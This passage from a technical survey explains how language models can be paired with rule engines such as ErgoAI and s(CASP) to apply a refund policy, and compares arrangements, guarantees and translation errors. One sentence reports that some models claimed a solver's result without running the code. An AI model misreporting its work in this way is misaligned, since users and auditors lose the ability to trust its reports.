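The default theory considers only rules whose conditions hold, and in Ana's case the conditions of all three rules hold. The rebooking rule conflicts with the other two because a refund and its denial always conflict. The lateness rule refutes the rebooking rule because it overrides that rule and nothing overrides it. The rebooking rule would otherwise refute the cancellation rule, but under this theory a refuted rule cannot refute anything. The cancellation rule therefore stands and supports the refund along with the lateness rule.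 ErgoAI's meaning of "overrides" thus reinstates sentence 1, whereas in the plain program only the lateness rule supports the refund.

Priorities often leave gaps. Grosof, Kifer and Dean (2013), in *Semantic Web Rules*, give the example of a vendor who requires 14 days' notice for orders from qualified customers and 30 days' notice for orders of minor parts, with no priority between the two rules. A qualified customer then orders a minor part. If the programmer has declared that two different notice periods oppose each other, each rule rebuts the other, and the result depends on the argumentation theory:

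- ErgoAI's default theory makes both conclusions false, so no notice period applies.
- Silk, an earlier system for the same language, makes both undefined, according to Andersen, Benyo and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding Rulelog Computations in Silk*.
- An alternative theory supplied with ErgoAI, RefuteCLP, makes both true and leaves the programmer to deal with the contradiction.

Kifer and Swift prefer "false" because "undefined" would spread to every conclusion that depends on the disputed one. Maier calls the first policy ambiguity blocking and the second ambiguity propagating. Blocking keeps a conflict local but can also hide it. Suppose the vendor has another rule that accepts an order immediately if no notice period applies. If both periods are false, the engine accepts the order immediately, although each of the conflicting rules required at least two weeks' notice. If both are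 undefined, the acceptance is undefined too, and someone will probably look into it. Propagation is the safer choice for answers that other people will audit.

A programmer can also cancel rules under stated conditions, for example to suspend all three refund rules during a strike. If two conflicting rules override each other, ErgoAI makes both conclusions undefined.

### Rulelog and ErgoAI

Rulelog combines these features. It extends Datalog, a simple rule language for databases, and uses the well-founded semantics throughout. Silk and Flora-2 were earlier implementations. ErgoAI succeeded Flora-2 and is now open source. It compiles rules into Prolog code for XSB, a Prolog system with tabling, and contains more than 200,000 lines of code. In CODORD, five systems generate ErgoAI programs from English text.

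Several features help with regulations. Rulelog can treat a relation as a value, so one pair of rules can define "connected through any number of steps" for flights, company ownership or family descent. It can describe objects by their attributes and let them inherit defaults. In one of Kifer and Swift's examples, people speak English unless their own entry names another language. Each rule can also carry information about itself, such as its author, that other rules can use.

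Rulelog also accepts general logical formulas as conclusions and converts them into ordinary rules. Andersen and colleagues use the sentence "A contractile vacuole is inactive in an isotonic environment." (A contractile vacuole is a part of a cell that pumps out water.) Besides the obvious rule, the conversion produces contrapositives, one of which lets the engine conclude that something active in an isotonic environment is not a contractile vacuole. These add conclusions that the sentence entails and that a programmer might forget to write. However, the rules the engine runs can look very different from those the author wrote, so anyone checking a derivation needs software to translate its steps back.

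If the airline corrects Ana's delay from four hours to two, ErgoAI updates every stored answer that depended on the old figure. Programmers can also write integrity constraints, which describe combinations of facts that must never occur, such as a flight being both cancelled and completed. They can have the engine warn about an update that creates such a combination, or undo the update.

These features make ErgoAI slower. Kifer and Swift timed it against plain XSB on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. On a search through 8 million states, ErgoAI took 202 seconds and XSB took 43. On simpler route-like queries, ErgoAI was typically three to four times slower, mainly because it stores extra data for explanations. The developers ran these tests themselves, and none of the tests used a legal or policy program. Still, an engine that can handle searches of this size should have little trouble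 applying a few hundred policy rules to one person's case.

### How the engines compare

Answer set programming is the main use of stable models. The programmer describes a problem in rules, and a solver such as clingo searches for stable models, which are also called answer sets. Most solvers first replace every variable with all its possible values, a step called grounding. The s(CASP) system uses the same semantics but works backwards from the query, as Prolog does, without grounding, so it builds only the part of a stable model needed to answer the query.

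The table gives computational difficulty as complexity classes, with the rules fixed and the number of facts growing. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those for which every "no" answer has such a proof. In languages with compound terms, a value can contain other values to any depth, as in "the voucher issued in exchange for the voucher issued in exchange for…".

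| System | Negation | Exceptions | Cost of a query | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog | Negation as failure; can loop on circular rules | "Not" conditions written by hand | No general bound with compound terms; may never finish | The successful search path, if extra software records it |
| Datalog | None, or stratified only | "Not" conditions, if the version allows them | P | A tree of rule applications, if the system records them |
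| Answer set programming | Stable models | "Not" conditions, plus constraints that rule out models | NP for brave reasoning, co-NP for cautious reasoning | Separate tools reconstruct the reasons afterwards |
| s(CASP) | Stable models, built only as far as the query needs | "Not" conditions and constraints | As for answer set programming without compound terms; no general bound with them | A tree in English that also justifies negated conditions |
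| ErgoAI | Well-founded semantics | Priorities, cancellation and a choice of argumentation theories | P if the size of terms is limited | A tree that the user can expand |

It is well known that every problem Datalog can express is in P. Charalambidis, Nomikos and Rondogiannis, in *The Expressive Power of Higher-Order Datalog*, also prove a converse, that Datalog can express every problem in P under an assumption about the form of the input. The figures for answer set programming come from *Complexity of Model Checking and Bounded Predicate Arities*, by Eiter, Faber and colleagues, and cover programs without disjunctions or weighted preferences, which can raise the complexity.

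If the rules can grow as well as the facts, the complexity classes rise from P to EXP and from NP to NEXP, largely because grounding can make a program exponentially longer. Eiter, Faber and colleagues show that limiting the number of arguments in each statement greatly reduces this complexity, and they note that nearly all known applications stay within such a limit. No polynomial-time procedure is known for the hardest problems in NP, but this does not imply that they need exponential time.

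Which engine is better depends on the question. Answer set solvers are good at problems with many interacting choices, such as drawing up a crew roster. Kifer and Swift acknowledge that ErgoAI would be slower at such work, but they expect it to scale better on long chains of connections. Deciding whether one person is due a refund seldom requires searching through combinations, so Datalog with stratified negation would be enough for the airline's policy. ErgoAI would mainly add a closer match between the rules and the text.

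### Explaining why a rule did not apply

Carl's flight was cancelled. He accepted a rebooking, arrived on time and got no refund. He will want to know why, but Prolog returns a "no" without a derivation, because "no" means only that every attempt to prove the query failed.

The s(CASP) system turns the failure into something it can prove. For each rule, its compiler writes dual rules, which state when the original does not apply. A rule with several conditions fails if any one of them fails, and a conclusion fails only if all the rules for it fail. For the refund program, the duals amount to this:

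- The airline does not owe X a refund if the cancellation rule fails and the lateness rule fails.
- The cancellation rule fails if the airline did not cancel X's flight, or if X accepted a rebooking.
- The lateness rule fails if X did not accept a rebooking, or if no recorded delay for X is more than three hours.

The engine can now run "not refund(carl)" as an ordinary query. With suitable English phrases for each statement, the justification would read roughly as follows:

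```
There is no evidence that the airline owes Carl a refund, because
    the cancellation rule does not apply, because
        Carl accepted a rebooking, and
    the lateness rule does not apply, because
        Carl's rebooked flight arrived 0 hours late, and
        0 is not more than 3.
```

The standard phrases in s(CASP) are "there is no evidence that" for negation as failure and "it is not the case that" for a statement someone has explicitly recorded as false. The difference matters to Carl because he can answer the first by producing evidence.

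Arias and colleagues tested these justifications on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of guidelines. For one patient, the program recommended ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug. The justification listed the patient's diagnosis and the measurement behind it. It also reported no evidence of pregnancy or a history of angioedema, a swelling condition. Either would make the drug dangerous, and a doctor can check for both. Another tool, xclingo, left out all the negated conditions. It also took 1 minute 53 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds for s(CASP), because it had to explain 1,024 stable models that differed only in treatments unrelated to the query. This was a single query in a comparison by s(CASP)'s own developers, but it shows why working backwards from the question suits explanation.

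Such justifications also work for obligations. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses s(CASP) for a case in which Jones borrows a car and has to return it by noon. In one version, he falls ill at eight o'clock, and the justification includes the illness as the exception that excuses him.

When rules have priorities, an explanation also has to include the overridden rules. In an example from Silk, eukaryotic cells, the type found in animals and plants, have nuclei under rule r1, but red blood cells, which are eukaryotic, have none under rule r2. When asked whether a red blood cell has a nucleus, Silk answers no and displays the argument on each side. It marks the argument for a nucleus as defeated and gives the reason, "r2 has a higher priority than r1". For Ana, a similar display would show the rebooking rule as an argument against the refund, defeated by the lateness rule.

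Producing such displays has been difficult. Silk's developers first generated extra rules to record the justifications, but the single sentence about contractile vacuoles produced 98 of them. They then switched to rebuilding the explanation from the stored tables whenever a user asked for one. Kifer and Swift report that ErgoAI's explanation mechanism is being redesigned.

A survey by Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, found more explanation methods for answer set programming (ASP) in the literature than working tools. None of the tools that explain individual answers supports the whole ASP language. For example, s(CASP) does not handle rules that count or sum values, which a policy on total compensation might need.

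Carl may find a contrastive explanation more useful, which explains why one outcome occurred and not another. The method in the survey looks for a small change to the program that would have produced the other outcome. In Carl's case, a delay of more than three hours would be enough. The survey names no software that implements this method.

A reader who checks only the English in a justification is trusting whoever wrote it. In s(CASP), the programmer can write a phrase for each kind of statement. xclingo allows similar notes on rules, and *XAI-LAW* (2026) uses them to explain court decisions. If the phrase for `hours_late` said "departed late" when the rule measured arrival, the English would be wrong even though the derivation was valid.

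### Queries that cost too much

Tabling prevents a search from looping when it returns to the same sub-goal, but some searches keep producing new sub-goals or answers forever. For example, an airline's rules might say that its original voucher is valid, and that any voucher issued in exchange for a valid voucher is also valid. A request for all valid vouchers then has infinitely many answers, each removed from the original by one more exchange than the last.

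ErgoAI can use a method called restraint to stop such a search early without giving a wrong answer. The programmer limits the size of answers. With a suitable limit, the engine returns the original voucher and the first three exchanges as true, plus one answer marked "undefined" that covers all longer chains. Grosof and Swift, who devised restraint, saw it as a form of bounded rationality, or reasoning within limited resources. A similar limit applies to sub-goals that keep growing. The programmer can also limit the number of answers to a sub-goal or the time spent on it, and choose whether the engine returns "undefined" or stops with an error when it reaches the limit.

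"Undefined" is much safer than "false" because of negation. Suppose the engine queries a slow booking database to check whether Ana accepted a rebooking, and the query times out. If the engine treated the missing answer as "false", the condition "not rebooked(ana)" would hold and the cancellation rule would grant a refund because of the timeout. With "undefined", the cancellation rule cannot settle the matter, so the refund is also undefined unless another rule decides it. Kifer and Swift state the general guarantee that, under restraint, whatever the engine reports as true or false has that value in the well-founded model, although some statements that are true or false there may be reported as undefined.

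Grosof and colleagues say that restraint in Rulelog "ensures worst-case polynomial time for query answering". The computation is therefore guaranteed to finish, but the answer may not be useful, because an engine with a very low limit could return "undefined" for almost every query.

"Undefined" also covers several situations. A refund might be undefined because of a timeout, a size limit, a circle of rules or, in some argumentation theories, an unresolved conflict. More computing time could settle the first two, but someone may need to change the rules to settle the others. Andersen and colleagues wanted justifications to show users which of these had occurred, but in 2013 Silk did not yet fully explain answers that were undefined because of restraint.

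## How the work is divided between model and engine

Answering a question such as Ana's requires writing the rules, recording the facts, framing the query and telling the user the result. Designers have divided these jobs among people, language models and engines in at least five ways, and errors can arise in different places in each. A component is a trusted part of a system if an error in it could make the answer wrong without any check detecting it.

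### The model translates and the engine answers

In the simplest arrangement, the model writes everything the engine runs. The model receives the airline's policy, Ana's story and her question, and outputs a logic program and a query. The engine runs them and returns "yes" with a derivation. Logic-LM (2023) works this way.

The answer can be trusted only if the engine and the model's translation are both correct, and the translation is less reliable. If the model leaves "not rebooked(X)" out of the cancellation rule, the program still runs and wrongly grants Carl a refund, even though every step of the derivation is valid.

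*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes the same failure in problems that list between four and ten constraints. If a model writes down only seven of nine constraints, the solver finds the best solution for those seven and reports it as optimal. In the experiments, a separate verifier with all nine constraints rejected the solution, but the solver's output did not show the model that any constraints were missing. An airline would have such a verifier only if someone had already translated its policy correctly.

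*Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that models also invented axioms with no basis in the source text, such as obligations that survive the end of a contract. The engine applies invented axioms in the same way as genuine ones.

### People write the rules and the model extracts the facts

An error in a rule can affect every passenger, while an error in Ana's facts affects only Ana. That is a reason to have specialists write and test the rules once and leave only the facts to the model. The model receives Ana's story and a list of things to find out, such as whether she accepted a rebooking and how many hours late she arrived. It outputs her three facts, and the engine works out the answer. Rajasekharan and colleagues' system for everyday physics had this design.

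The user now has to trust the specialists' rules, the extracted facts and the engine. Extracting facts is a smaller job than writing rules, but it still takes judgement. If Ana writes "they put me on the evening flight", the model has to classify this as accepting a rebooking or merely having no choice.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, tested this arrangement with eleven models on three tasks of 94 questions each. They wrote the definitions in OWL, a web standard for describing classes and relations, and the rules in SWRL, which adds if-then rules to OWL. One task was to recognise hearsay, which under US federal rules is a statement made out of court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. For example, a friend's remark that Tom was in town is hearsay if a witness repeats it to prove he was there, but something Arthur told Bill in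 English is not hearsay if it is offered only to prove that Arthur knew English. The other tasks were to decide whether a scientific abstract describes a method being applied to a given task, and whether a statement about a clinical trial follows from the trial's eligibility criteria.

For each question, the model picked out the relevant items in the text, marked each listed condition as true or false, and gave its reasons. A rule engine called Pellet then applied the rule. In a comparison version, the model extracted facts in the same way but chose the final answer itself. The averages over all models and tasks were:

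| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers after a few worked examples | 78.4% | 85.3% | 69.0% | 75.2% |
| Model reasons step by step | 77.6% | 85.7% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Model extracts facts, engine answers | 80.0% | 79.4% | 84.7% | 79.8% |
| Model extracts facts, model answers | 73.6% | 77.7% | 71.2% | 70.1% |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of true cases that get a "yes", and F1 combines the two. The engine scores 4.6 points higher in F1 than prompting with a few worked examples, but only 1.6 points higher in accuracy. Most of the difference comes from the engine answering "yes" more often, which identifies more true cases but also produces more wrong "yes" answers.

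The engine's advantage is much clearer when both versions start from extracted facts. F1 fell by 9.7 points when the model answered instead of the engine, even though each rule was only a short list of conditions that all had to hold. Sadowski and Chudziak considered whether a model might correct its own extraction errors when given all the facts together, but they found no sign of this.

The gap is weak evidence about difficult inference, however. It was widest, at 19.9 points, on clinical trials, where the rule's main condition is that the statement follows from the eligibility criteria. That condition is the question itself, so the model answered it during extraction and the engine mostly passed the answer on. On hearsay, where the rule has five conditions, the gap was 0.7 points.

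The rules also had no exceptions or negated conditions, so they were simpler than the airline's policy. OWL does not treat an unrecorded statement as false, so for Ben to get his refund under the cancellation rule, the model would have to record that he did not accept a rebooking. When Sadowski and Chudziak asked models to judge both a condition and its opposite, F1 fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

They also tried the method on diagnosing respiratory infections, a task at which they expected it to fail. It achieved an F1 score of 14.5%, against 97.9% for a model given a few worked examples. The same symptoms fit several illnesses, so no rule about symptoms can determine the diagnosis. A refund policy suits the method better because the airline wrote it to decide who gets a refund.

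### The model answers and the engine checks

Another way to use trusted rules is to let the model answer first. It reads the policy in English and generates this answer for Ana: "Yes, the airline owes you a refund, because your rebooked flight arrived more than three hours late." A translator, usually another call to a language model, splits the answer into claims and writes each one as a query. The engine tries to derive each claim from a knowledge base of rules and facts that people maintain. Ana receives the answer with a verdict on each claim. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are a commercial example.

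Relying on a claim that passes the engine's check means trusting the knowledge base, the translation of the answer and the engine, but not the model that wrote the answer.

A failed check is hard to interpret. The claim may be false, or the knowledge base may lack a fact or rule. A correct answer can also fail because the translator wrote `late_arrival(ana, 4)` where the knowledge base uses `hours_late(ana, 4)`. Such false alarms waste time, but they don't mislead Ana if the system explains what a failure means.

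Omissions by the translator are more dangerous. Suppose the model adds that Ana will have her money within seven days. If the translator writes no query for this, the promise reaches her unchecked, in an answer whose other claims have all passed. A translation that is weaker than the English has the same effect. If the translator turns "more than three hours late" into "late", the engine can approve the claim for someone who arrived ten minutes late.

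If the engine can derive Ana's refund, the airline could return the engine's answer instead of the model's. Checking the model's answer is more useful when the rules cover only part of what people ask. A customer-service chatbot also has to explain how to fill in the form and where to send it, and the engine can check what the chatbot says about the refund itself without a logic program for everything else.

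### The engine reports and the model decides

LOGicalThought uses the engine's results as material for the model's own judgement. It receives a set of guidelines, a scenario and a hypothesis, which for Ana would be the policy, her story and the statement that the airline owes her a refund. It outputs one of three labels: the guidelines and scenario entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. Nananukul and colleagues divide the work into three stages:

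1. **Summary.** The model selects the guidelines that it considers relevant. It then writes an outline of how their clauses and concepts relate, a list of facts such as "Ana, accepted, rebooking", and a few English questions whose answers should settle the hypothesis.
2. **Logic program.** The model turns the facts, outline and questions into ErgoAI facts, rules, priorities and queries. The system drops whatever does not compile and runs the queries on the rest. If the queries themselves don't compile, it continues with the program alone.
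3. **Decision.** A model reads the summary, the remaining program and the engine's answers, and writes a numbered analysis. One more call chooses the label. In the published template, this call receives only the hypothesis and the analysis, without the program or the engine's answers.

Compiling a program tests its form but not its meaning. Two of the three sample programs in the paper contain a rule that misstates its source. One is meant to encode a clause of US tax law about stepfathers and stepmothers but instead covers a parent's brother or sister. The other comes from *Dungeons & Dragons*, which forbids willingly ending a move in another creature's space. The hypothesis was that Nyssa may end her move in an ally's space unless her speed is 0. The generated program turns this hypothesis into a rule that lets any creature with a speed above 0 do so, which contradicts the rulebook.

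Nananukul and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks: 1,000 hypotheses about contracts, 261 about US tax law, 200 about clinical trials and 149 about *Dungeons & Dragons*. Existing tests of this kind had become too easy. LLaMA 3.3, for example, scored 90% on contracts with a simple prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite hypotheses to include a negation, an implication ("if … then") or an exception ("unless"), and checked samples by hand.

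LOGicalThought's headline result is an 11.84% improvement across all models over the average of four ordinary prompting methods, one of which did not show the model the guidelines. The reported gain over the best of the four is the roughly four points mentioned earlier, though the individual results for the 24 pairs of model and benchmark show an average gain of only about three points. LOGicalThought beat all four methods in 20 of the pairs, but many of the individual gains are no larger than the statistical uncertainty.

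The results also varied by type of reasoning. The gains below are the largest over the best ordinary method on any one benchmark, so the average gains are smaller.

| Type of hypothesis | Largest gain, in points | Benchmarks where accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10.2 | Tax law (by 3.2) and clinical trials (by 0.7) |
| Implication | 13.2 | None |
| Exception | 5.5 | Contracts (by 0.8) |

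The best gain was smallest for hypotheses with exceptions, which is disappointing because ErgoAI's handling of exceptions was a main reason for choosing it. Without the summary, the program and the engine's answers raised accuracy by 2.4% over step-by-step prompting. The summary alone raised it by 0.5%, and all three together raised it by 7.4%.

Higher accuracy does not restore the engine's guarantee, because the model could choose "contradiction" even when a perfect program entails that the airline owes Ana a refund. Accuracy can rise partly because the model can override a bad program. If the engine derived that Alice's uncle was her stepfather, a model that had learned the tax code might override that result and choose the right label. But the system's answer would then conflict with its derivation, and an auditor could find out which was right only by working through the tax code again.

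A model can also overrule a good program. Sadowski and Chudziak's comparison suggests that this happens often, since F1 fell when the model made the final decision. *Know Your Limits* found that models overlooked constraints that were in the formal version of a text and that a solver applied correctly. Some models also presented "entailment" or "contradiction" as a solver's result without running the code, which would have returned "neutral". A system should therefore take the result directly from the engine, never from a model's report of it.

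Nananukul and colleagues did not test a version in which the engine's answer was final, so their results cannot show whether the last step helped or hurt. A safer system built from the same parts would return the engine's answer when the model agrees with it and send disagreements to a person. It would answer fewer questions, but every answer it gave would have a derivation.

### The model writes a proof and a checker tests each step

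The model can also do the reasoning itself, as long as it writes every step in a form that a program can check. For Ana, the premises and proof would look like this, with formulas in place of the English:

```
p1  Ana accepted a rebooking.                                premise
p2  Ana's rebooked flight arrived four hours late.           premise
p3  The airline owes a refund to anyone who accepted a
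    rebooking and arrived more than three hours late.        premise

s1  Ana arrived more than three hours late.                  from p2
s2  The airline owes Ana a refund.                           from p1, p3, s1
```

The program checks step s2 by using a solver to test whether p1, p3 and s1 could all be true while "the airline owes Ana a refund" is false. They could not, so the step follows. In symbols, a conclusion c follows from the cited statements D if D ∧ ¬c is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes every statement in D true and c false.

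*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these local checks are enough to show that the premises entail the answer. The first step cites only premises, so the premises entail it. Each later step cites premises or earlier conclusions that the premises already entail, so the premises entail that step too, and so on up to the answer. As with Lean, this guarantee does not depend on how the model found the proof.

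The proof depends on the formal premises being faithful to the text and consistent with each other, on no steps supporting each other in a circle, and on the parser and solver working correctly. The premises would be inconsistent if, for example, a translator wrote sentences 1 and 2 of the airline's policy as strict rules, because the rules would both grant and deny Carl a refund. Any step that cited those two rules and the facts of his case would then pass, whatever its conclusion, because contradictory premises entail everything.

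The checker also uses ordinary mathematical logic, which has no negation as failure, so Ben's proof would need an explicit premise that he did not accept a rebooking. Someone has to supply that premise or add a rule that anything the airline has not recorded did not happen.

Zhang and colleagues' system, Proof-R1, uses the checker to train models. It scores each step of a model's proof and adjusts the model to make high-scoring steps more likely. A malformed step scores 0. A well-formed step scores 0.1 if its conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if it follows but names the wrong rule of inference or adds nothing new, and 1 if it passes every check. Later steps can rely only on conclusions that have passed. The system then traces back from the answer to find the steps that support it. If the answer is right, only those steps gain credit for it. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step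 Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), which came earlier, uses nearly the same step format but scores the solution as a whole.

Training made a large difference to the proofs. ProverQA and FOLIO, the tests in the table, are collections of logic puzzles. Each cell gives the result before and after training:

| Model and test | Correct answers | Steps that follow | Steps that also fit the rule they name |
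|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-9B on ProverQA | 72% → 89% | 83% → 95% | 52% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on ProverQA | 46% → 54% | 50% → 55% | 9% → 23% |
| Qwen3-8B on FOLIO | 89% → 91% | 64% → 83% | 39% → 60% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 89% of the FOLIO questions correctly, but more than a third of its steps failed the check, so a correct answer is weak evidence that its proof is valid. Even after training, many proofs would still contain a faulty step. These models are small, and larger ones probably make fewer such errors, but a system that must provide assurance has to reject any answer whose supporting steps don't all pass.

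The checker looks reliable. Zhang and colleagues reran 31,588 step checks from one model's answers with two other solvers and the proof assistant Isabelle. Some of these programs left steps undecided, but none contradicted the original solver.

Zhang and colleagues gave the models each premise in both English and logic, so their experiments did not test translation. *PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which the model reads premises in English and writes both the premises and the steps in a formal language. It uses Non-Axiomatic Logic, which attaches two numbers to each statement. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the statement, and the confidence is w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence. For each step, an engine works out every conclusion the logic allows from the two premises and grades the model's conclusion by how closely it matches.

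A conclusion with a high grade in this system can still be false. Non-Axiomatic Logic allows induction with reduced confidence, for example from "robins are birds" and "robins are singers" to "birds are singers". This may suit weighing uncertain evidence, but it is too weak for deciding who is legally owed money.

Li and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 100 examples and tested them on 100 two-step problems. Combining the best first step from one model with the best second step from another helped the smaller models most. In many settings, though, at most a fifth of the answers counted as valid, even under fairly loose standards. The grading cannot trace a premise back to its source sentence, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A model can therefore invent a premise and reason from it correctly, so a person has to accept or reject each premise.

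Two other systems try to close this gap. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each sentence of a model's written reasoning into logic. If a sentence doesn't follow from what the system has already accepted, it looks for a premise that would support the sentence and records whether that premise comes from the source document or from common sense. A reader can then concentrate on the premises, although the search may well find a false premise that makes the step valid. *LogicTrack* (2026) checks each step before the model writes the next one and logs the results, so it can catch an error before later steps build on it.

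None of these checks catches a mistranslated premise. Suppose the translator renders the policy's "more than three hours late" as "at least three hours late", and Dana's rebooked flight arrives exactly three hours late. The proof that the airline owes her a refund passes at every step in every solver, but the policy doesn't entitle her to one. Such a proof may be more misleading than an unsupported answer, because a reader who sees that a program has checked every step has less reason to go back to the policy.

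### Turning a derivation back into prose

Most users cannot read a logical derivation, so the system has to translate it into English, which can introduce an error after all the checks have finished. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) treats this translation as a separate part of the system and points out that the final answer can be wrong even when the solver's verdict is correct.

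A model can easily change the meaning of a derivation when it rewords it. Carl's derivation begins "There is no evidence that the airline owes Carl a refund" and gives two reasons: he accepted a rebooking, and he arrived 0 hours late. A model might retell this as "The airline does not owe Carl a refund, because his new flight arrived on time." This reads better, but it turns a lack of evidence into a denial and leaves out the rebooking. If Carl had not accepted the rebooking, the cancellation rule would have given him a refund.

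The instructions to the model affect the risk. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, the prompt asks for "flowing prose, as if explaining to a smart friend" and forbids numbered steps. The model may start from the conclusion or the most important insight. The resulting text is varied, but an auditor would struggle to match its sentences to the steps of the proof. The prompt in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) makes checking easier. The model writes one short line of explanation for each step and copies the original formula underneath, so a reader who knows logic can compare them.

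Fixed templates remove the model from this stage. *Moxia* (2026), a system for mathematical problems, has a display program that receives only the recorded steps and cannot add any. Its designers prefer "a thin true explanation to a rich invented one". In a test, 4,770 of the system's 4,780 correct answers came with a derivation. For seven of the other ten, the system reported that no explanation was available.

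Templates produce stiff writing, such as "0 is not more than 3" in Carl's justification. A template can also be wrong, but people can check its wording once and reuse it for every passenger, while a model writes new text each time. For a decision that someone may appeal, the airline should give the template version as the official reason and offer the model's version only as a reading aid.

### Trusted parts and guarantees

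Every arrangement also requires the policy to be in force and the facts of the case to be true. The last two rows describe what an English explanation adds to any of the arrangements in the other rows.

| Arrangement | Trusted parts | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Model translates, engine answers | The model's rules, facts and query; the engine | The answer follows from the generated program |
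| People write rules, model extracts facts, engine answers | The people's rules; the model's facts; the engine | The answer follows from the people's rules and the extracted facts |
| Model answers, engine checks | The knowledge base; the translation of the answer, including anything it leaves out; the engine | Each approved claim, as translated, follows from the knowledge base |
| Engine reports, model decides | The model's program and its final judgement; the engine | Nothing about the final answer; only the engine's own results follow from the program |
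| Model writes a proof, checker tests each step | The formal premises; the checker | The answer follows from the premises, if every step that supports it passes and the logic allows only valid deduction |
| Model retells the derivation | The model's wording, each time | Nothing about the retelling |
| Template displays the derivation | The wording of each template; the display program | Each sentence corresponds to a recorded step |

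## Turning text into rules, facts and queries

Nearly every way of combining a language model with a rule engine relies on translating the policy, the case or the answer. Translating the three-sentence refund policy takes five steps, and a small mistake in any of them can produce a program that runs without errors but gives a wrong answer.

### Translating the refund policy

The translator begins by choosing predicates. A predicate names a property or relation, and its arguments are the things it applies to. The refund program gives `cancelled` one argument, the passenger, which is enough for a single trip. Suppose the airline cancelled Ana's flight in March, when she accepted no rebooking, and another in June, when she accepted one and arrived on time. The airline owes her a refund for March, but the program records only `cancelled(ana)` and `rebooked(ana)`, so the cancellation rule fails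 and the engine returns "no" for both trips. Each predicate needs a second argument for the booking, just as "parent" needed a date in the British Nationality Act program.

Next, the translator has to resolve references. In "a passenger whose rebooked flight arrives more than three hours late", the word "whose" ties the flight to the passenger. A logic program makes this link by repeating a variable, and a translator can easily lose it:

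```
refund(X) if rebooked(X) and hours_late(Y, H) and H > 3.
```

Under this rule, X gets a refund if X accepted a rebooking and anyone arrived more than three hours late. Carl gets a refund because Ana was late, even though he arrived on time.

The third step is to find the exceptions and their priorities. Sentence 2 denies a refund to passengers who accept a rebooking, and a careless translator may reverse it:

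```
refund(X) if not rebooked(X).
```

Eve's flight left on time and she never needed a rebooking, so this rule gives her a refund. The translator can just as easily drop a priority, such as the line `\overrides(lateness, rebooking)` in the ErgoAI version of the policy. The lateness and rebooking rules then conflict with no priority between them, and ErgoAI's default theory accepts neither. The rebooking rule still defeats the cancellation rule, so the engine returns "no" for Ana.

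The facts must then use the same vocabulary as the rules. Carl writes that he agreed to take the evening flight, and a model records `accepted_new_flight(carl)`, but the rules use only `rebooked`. The cancellation rule contains `not rebooked(X)`, which holds for Carl because `rebooked(carl)` is missing from the facts, so he wrongly gets a refund. If the rules used `rebooked` only as a positive condition, the mismatch could at worst hide a conclusion. Unit errors can also lead to wrong refunds, for example when a model records a rebooked passenger's 20-minute delay as 20 hours.

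The last step is the query. Ana, Ben and Carl were all booked on flight 12, and someone asks whether the airline owes everyone on that flight a refund. A literal translation might be:

```
booked(X, flight12) and refund(X)
```

The engine looks for one passenger who satisfies both conditions, finds Ana and answers "yes". The translator has replaced "every" with "some", words that logicians call quantifiers. A correct query looks for a passenger on the flight who is not due a refund, and the answer is "yes" only if the engine finds none. Here it finds Carl, so the answer is "no".

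### Translating facts

By 2023, language models could translate simple facts into logic very well. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) gave GPT-3 a list of permitted predicates and a few example translations, then asked it to translate new sentences. "Max journeyed to the bathroom" becomes `go(Max, bathroom)`. People wrote the rules, and an answer set solver worked out the answers.

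One test was bAbI, 20 reading tasks built from simple generated stories about people who move around and carry things. GPT-3 alone got 80.3% of the answers right, or 86.2% when it reasoned step by step. With the solver, it got 99.99% right. Only two answers differed from the official ones, and both questions were ambiguous.

StepGame, a harder test, requires working out where one object lies relative to another from a chain of clues. With five clues, step-by-step reasoning got 35% right and the solver version got 92.9%. The first figure comes from only 100 questions, but the gap is far too large to be chance. A smaller GPT-3 model with the same rules got 62.4%, which suggests that translation was its main weakness.

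Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could not reliably turn clock positions such as "2 o'clock" into directions until the prompt listed them all. It did better with predicates that followed the wording of the sentence than with logically equivalent ones that did not. It also usually did better with one sentence at a time, provided the sentences were independent. The last finding does not apply to the refund policy, because sentence 3 is an exception to sentence 2.

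Rajasekharan and colleagues used the s(CASP) engine in a similar way for arithmetic word problems. In one, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left. The model writes the gift as `transfer(joan, sam, X, 1, q)`, where X is the unknown number, 1 marks the time and q marks the statement as the question. The question uses the same vocabulary as the facts. The researchers had to write the arithmetic rules by hand, so they selected 91 problems with similar logic.

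### Why rules are harder

To translate a fact, the translator fills the slots of an existing predicate. A rule has to give the right result for new passengers, so the translator must also choose variables, work out what each "whose" refers to and collect exceptions that may be pages apart.

*VERUS-LM* (Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens, 2025) describes a system that works in two phases. First, without seeing any question, a language model reads a description of the subject, lists the predicates needed and writes the rules. When a question arrives, a small classifier identifies which of eight kinds of reasoning it requires, and a language model extracts the details. The engine, IDP-Z3, then computes the answer. An insurer could use one knowledge base to tell customers whether they are eligible, if not, why, and which car would give them the lowest premium.

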